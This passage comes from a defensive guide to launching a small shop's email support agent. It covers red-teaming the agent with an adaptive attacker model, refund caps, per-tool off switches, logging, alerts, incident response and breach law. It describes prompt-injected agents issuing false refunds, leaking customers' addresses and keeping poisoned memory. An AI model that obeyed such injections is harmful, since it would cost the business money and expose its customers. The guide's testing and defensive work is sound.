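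The limits are also only as reliable as the code that enforces them. In Anthropic's experience, established virtual machines and containers held up, and the failures were in parts its own engineers had built around them, including the proxy that let Cowork's files out. The shop can use a standard sandbox, but it has to write the order lookup and the refund check itself. Those few dozen lines of code deserve more of the owners' attention than the wording of the agent's instructions.

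## Launching, monitoring and responding

The order lookup and the refund check are ordinary code, so the shop's owners can test them thoroughly before launch. The model is harder to test, and some problems will appear only once strangers are using the agent. The table gives rough, illustrative estimates of the work for a shop that has already limited its tools.

| Step | Before launch | Afterwards |
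|---|---|---|
| Attack a copy of the agent | 12 hours | 2 hours after each change |
| Set spending and rate limits | 2 hours | A few minutes a month |
| Build a switch for each tool | 3 hours | A few minutes a quarter to check them |
| Log every run | 8 hours | 10 minutes a day to read the alerts |
| Publish a contact for vulnerability reports | 1 hour | Depends on the reports |
| Write and rehearse an incident plan | 4 hours | 2 hours a quarter |

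The total before launch is 30 hours, or ten for each owner.

### Attacking the agent before strangers do

The easiest test uses a short script, instead of the model, to call each tool the way a hijacked model might. The script could request a £900 refund on a £30 order, a second refund on the same order, another customer's address or a page on an internal network. Every call should fail. If one succeeds, the owners should fix the code before launch, however well the model behaves.

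To test the model, the owners set up a copy of the agent that uses invented customers and the payment service's test mode. They choose perhaps ten harmful goals from the threat model. For each goal, a second language model writes an injection, reads the record of what the agent did, and revises the injection. The owners should judge each attempt by the agent's tool calls, because a hijacked agent may still send a normal reply.

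Injections succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could adapt them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the share rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Part of the rise comes from the additional attempts. Against Sonnet 5, attacks meant to change something in an application succeeded on 8% of tasks, compared with 41% for attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer. The shop should therefore score false refunds separately from misleading replies.

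Emails in Irarrázaval's challenge cost about five cents each in the first three days and about eight cents each overall. At those rates, 64 attempts at each of ten goals would cost roughly $30 to $50, plus the cost of running the attacking model.

The attacking model could spend all 64 attempts on variations of one idea. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that a test that omits a technique can overstate an agent's resistance, no matter how adaptive it is within the techniques it covers. The owners can start the search from several openings, such as a routine business request, a forged message from an owner and an instruction in a delivery note.

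The model will probably obey at least one injection in pre-launch testing. The owners can still launch if the tools reject every harmful call that follows, because they designed the tools' limits for this case. They should record how often the model obeys an injection so that they can compare later versions.

Builders need to repeat both tests after any change to the model, the instructions or a tool. Jia and colleagues found that even moving the list of tools within the context can change the success rate. Replaying old attacks takes minutes and shows whether an old weakness has returned, but finding new weaknesses requires a new search. According to Gavish, Google also runs simulated attacks with and without each new defence to measure what it adds. The same comparison could show the shop that an email filter stops few attacks and should be removed.

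### Limits, switches and a contact

The shop already has a daily budget for model usage, but one sender could use it all up. A limit of ten emails a day per address would stop a careless script but not someone with many addresses, so the owners could also reserve half the budget for people who have placed an order. A second spending limit, set with the model's supplier, protects the shop if its own counter has a bug.

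*Hardening a free public AI tool against prompt injection in 2 hours* describes how Ennes, a developer, protected a free website that mocks people's cover letters. He limited requests per visitor and capped the length of each answer, so that he estimated 10,000 requests would cost about $3. He also added a switch that turns the tool off in about 30 seconds, which a friend could use from a phone while he slept.

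The shop needs an off switch for each tool as well as one for the whole agent. Owners who can only stop everything will hesitate when the evidence is weak, because stopping the agent leaves 40 customers a day waiting for answers. If they switch off refunds alone, the agent can keep answering questions and leave refunds for a person. These switches have to be in the harness rather than in the agent's instructions.

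People who find a flaw also need a reporting address that a person reads. Cline acted on Khan's report only after he published it, more than five weeks after he first wrote. The shop shouldn't use its support address for this, because the agent would read the report, which may contain a working injection.

### What a refund cap is worth

The owners estimate the expected loss from injections by multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate and the average loss per success. Suppose the shop receives 500 attempts a month and the agent follows 0.1% of them. That averages half a success a month. If a cap limits each refund to $100, the expected loss is $50 a month. If each success costs $5,000, the expected loss is $2,500 a month.

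The cap reduces the expected loss by a factor of 50 whatever the success rate is. At a 1% success rate, the expected loss would be $500 with the cap and $25,000 without it. The owners therefore gain more from the cap than from trying to estimate the success rate precisely, which they have no good way to do.

The same calculation can also count against a precaution. If the shop received only 20 attempts a year, the expected annual loss without a cap would be about $100, barely enough to pay for an afternoon's work.

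But the calculation assumes that successes are independent. Someone who finds wording that works will use it again and may share it, so the 0.1% rate no longer applies to those later attempts. Suppose 100 of the shop's past customers try the wording over a weekend and it works for half of them. With only the $100 cap on each refund, the shop would lose $5,000. A daily limit of $200 on total refunds, close to the shop's £150, would reduce that to $400.

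Even with the daily cap, the shop could lose $6,000 if nobody noticed for a month. The owners check the refunds each morning to limit how many days the losses can continue.

### Releasing powers in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures. At the shop, the agent could begin by drafting replies and proposing refunds for an owner to approve. At two minutes an email, these reviews would take 80 minutes a day. After two weeks, the agent could start sending replies without approval, and later paying refunds. Opening links would come last because links can bring in text from anywhere on the web.

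Two weeks of drafts would cover about 560 emails. If the owners found no serious mistake in any of them, the true rate of such mistakes on ordinary email would probably be below about 0.5%. They would still know little about attacks, so the limits stay in place at every stage.

The six agencies, writing mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A shop can reasonably treat a capped refund as low-risk, but looking up home addresses is harder to justify. The lookup tool could omit them, since the agent rarely needs an address to discuss a broken kettle.

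The owners should delay a feature if it could do more harm than they can accept and no code limits that harm. They should also delay it if they couldn't switch it off separately or work out afterwards what it had done. If the sandbox for links isn't ready, for example, the shop can launch without the link tool and have a person look at the photographs. Automatic goodwill payments above the order price can also wait, because a person can approve the few that arise.

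The shop would do better to launch on a weekday morning, when all three owners can read the logs and reach the switches. Ennes released his tool on a Friday afternoon and realised that evening that it was open to attack.

The owners should also expect their suppliers' fraud systems to react to a flood of messages, as Google's did when it suspended Irrarázaval's account. The agent's mailbox should therefore be separate from the account they use for everything else, and the website should list another way to reach them.

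### What to log

Microsoft (2026) warns that attempts to access sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging. For each run, the shop's harness should save the email, the text of any linked page, the notes and order records it added, every proposed tool call with its values, and the result, including any refusal. It should also record the versions of the model and the instructions.

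The log should include a copy of the page the agent read, because the page's owner can change it after the attack. It should also include the model's exact output, because the same input may produce something different next time, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) points out. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

These records also help after a leak. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre notes that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove what data someone accessed. The shop might then have to treat all 3,000 customers as affected, even if the agent had looked up only two orders.

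Ennes advises the opposite, logging results rather than prompts. His log holds only a result code, scrambled identifiers and a few numbers, which is enough to reveal a pattern of abuse. That suits a tool with no private data, but the shop couldn't reconstruct a false refund from a result code. Full logs create a second store of customers' addresses and complaints, so the owners can keep the logs in a separate account and delete them after, say, 90 days. A much shorter period would be risky, because an instruction saved in an agent's memory may have no effect for weeks.

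### What to watch for

A filter that looks for suspicious wording may flag more honest customers than attackers. If it wrongly flags 1% of the shop's 1,200 emails a month, the owners will have 12 false alarms to read. The filter is still useful for estimating how many attempts the shop receives, though it will miss well-disguised ones.

Unusual actions are usually better evidence. OpenAI has a system called Safe Url that detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer, and it doesn't need to recognise the injection that caused it. The shop can set alerts for simpler events:

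- The refund tool rejects an amount above the order price.
- The agent asks for an order that belongs to someone else.
- The link tool tries to reach an internal address.
- Refunds reach the daily total before noon.

A rejected refund deserves attention even though the shop lost no money, because the model may have obeyed an attacker. Other successful attacks are harder to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hijacked purchasing agent whose actions look legitimate in the logs because it performs them under its own trusted identity. An undeserved £30 refund would look just as legitimate in the shop's logs, so an owner should compare a few refunds each week with the emails that led to them.

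The harness could also switch off a tool automatically after several rejected calls. This would protect the shop at night, but an attacker could trigger it on purpose to stop honest customers getting refunds. Pausing the tool for a few hours and messaging the owners is a fair compromise.

### After a suspected success

The owners should write the plan before they need it, because they may be following it late at night.

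1. Switch off the tool involved.
2. Copy the logs, the saved notes, the hostile email and any page it linked to.
3. Revoke and replace every credential the agent could have exposed, then check that the old ones no longer work.
4. Delete poisoned notes and any stored copies of hostile pages.
5. Search the logs for similar runs and list the customers affected.
6. Tell those customers, and the regulator if the law requires it.
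7. Fix the tool, repeat the attack against it, and restore it in stages.

A single false refund might take a morning to deal with. A leak of addresses could occupy all three owners for several days.

Published guidance differs on the order of the first steps. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containing the attack. Another survey titled *SoK*, on the attack surface of agentic AI, begins with isolating the agent, revoking its credentials and blocking its outgoing traffic. The shop can order its steps by whether they destroy evidence. Switching off a tool should come first, because it destroys no evidence and may stop the loss. Because deleting notes destroys evidence, the shop should quarantine them and record where they came from before deleting anything, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends.

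Malicious content is difficult to remove from an agent's memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the 310 cases in *MemSecBench* on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. When they asked the poisoned agents to clean up, only 56.1% of attempts removed the malicious content and kept all the useful memories. In one example, an agent stores a supplier's temporary payment instruction without its expiry date, then follows it weeks later and pays the wrong account.

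The owners should therefore clean the notes themselves rather than ask the agent to do it. *memorywire* (2026) describes a system that records every addition to memory, so a person can trace a poisoned entry to the call that created it. The system sets aside entries that mix malicious and legitimate content for a person to review. The shop's notes are easier to clean because each is a phrase from a fixed list, though a hijacked agent could still have attached the wrong phrase to an order.

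According to *Bad Memory* (2026), a model may refuse an injected instruction but still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could follow it. A service that lets its agent save free text should therefore check the agent's memory after any serious injection attempt, even a failed one.

The final fix has to close the path the attacker used. Blocking the exact wording takes minutes, and Gavish says Google uses such "point fixes" because they are faster than retraining a model, but the next attacker will phrase the request differently. If an attacker used an email to obtain someone else's order, the lasting repair is in the code that looks up orders. The owners should then add the attack and several variants to their saved tests, and tell the supplier if the flaw was in a product they bought.

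### Reporting a breach

An inflated refund wouldn't normally count as a personal data breach, because it usually exposes nobody's data, but sending a customer's address to a stranger would.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells small businesses to start a log as soon as they discover a breach. They must report a breach that meets the reporting threshold without undue delay and within 72 hours of discovering it. A business that finds a reportable leak on Friday evening has until Monday evening at the latest. The first report can be incomplete, and the business can send further details later.

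If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the business must also tell them without undue delay, according to the ICO's *Personal data breaches*. The risk depends on the person as well as the data. The shop may not know which customers a leaked address would endanger, so it has good reason to tell everyone affected.

The EU's general deadline for reporting a breach to regulators is also 72 hours. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet agreed its own. Until the change becomes law, the existing rule applies.

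All 50 US states have breach notification laws, and National Law Review notes that their deadlines and definitions of personal information have changed. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to tell affected residents within 30 calendar days, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The California State Assembly's analysis says a business may take longer if law enforcement needs the delay, or if the business needs time to establish the extent of the breach and restore its systems. If it has to notify more than 500 residents, it must also send a sample notice to the state's Attorney General within 15 days of telling them. A shop that ships abroad should find out before launch which of these laws apply to it, since a 72-hour deadline leaves little time to find a lawyer.

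### Agents that need little of this

Ennes's cover-letter tool has no customer records and can't send messages or spend money beyond its own running costs. If someone hijacked it completely, Ennes could lose a few dollars and some reputation. His two hours of work were probably enough, even though he reports no adaptive tests and only estimates that the basic checks stop 99% of casual abuse.

A builder with a similar agent can start with a spending limit, a rate limit and an off switch, and skip the staged release and the full logs. The incident plan can be short and mainly needs to say who can turn the agent off. The builder should reconsider these choices when the agent gains a tool or access to private data. If Ennes let his tool email its verdict to any address a visitor typed in, for example, strangers could use it to send abuse in his company's name. He would then need to limit recipients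 and keep a record of what the tool sent.
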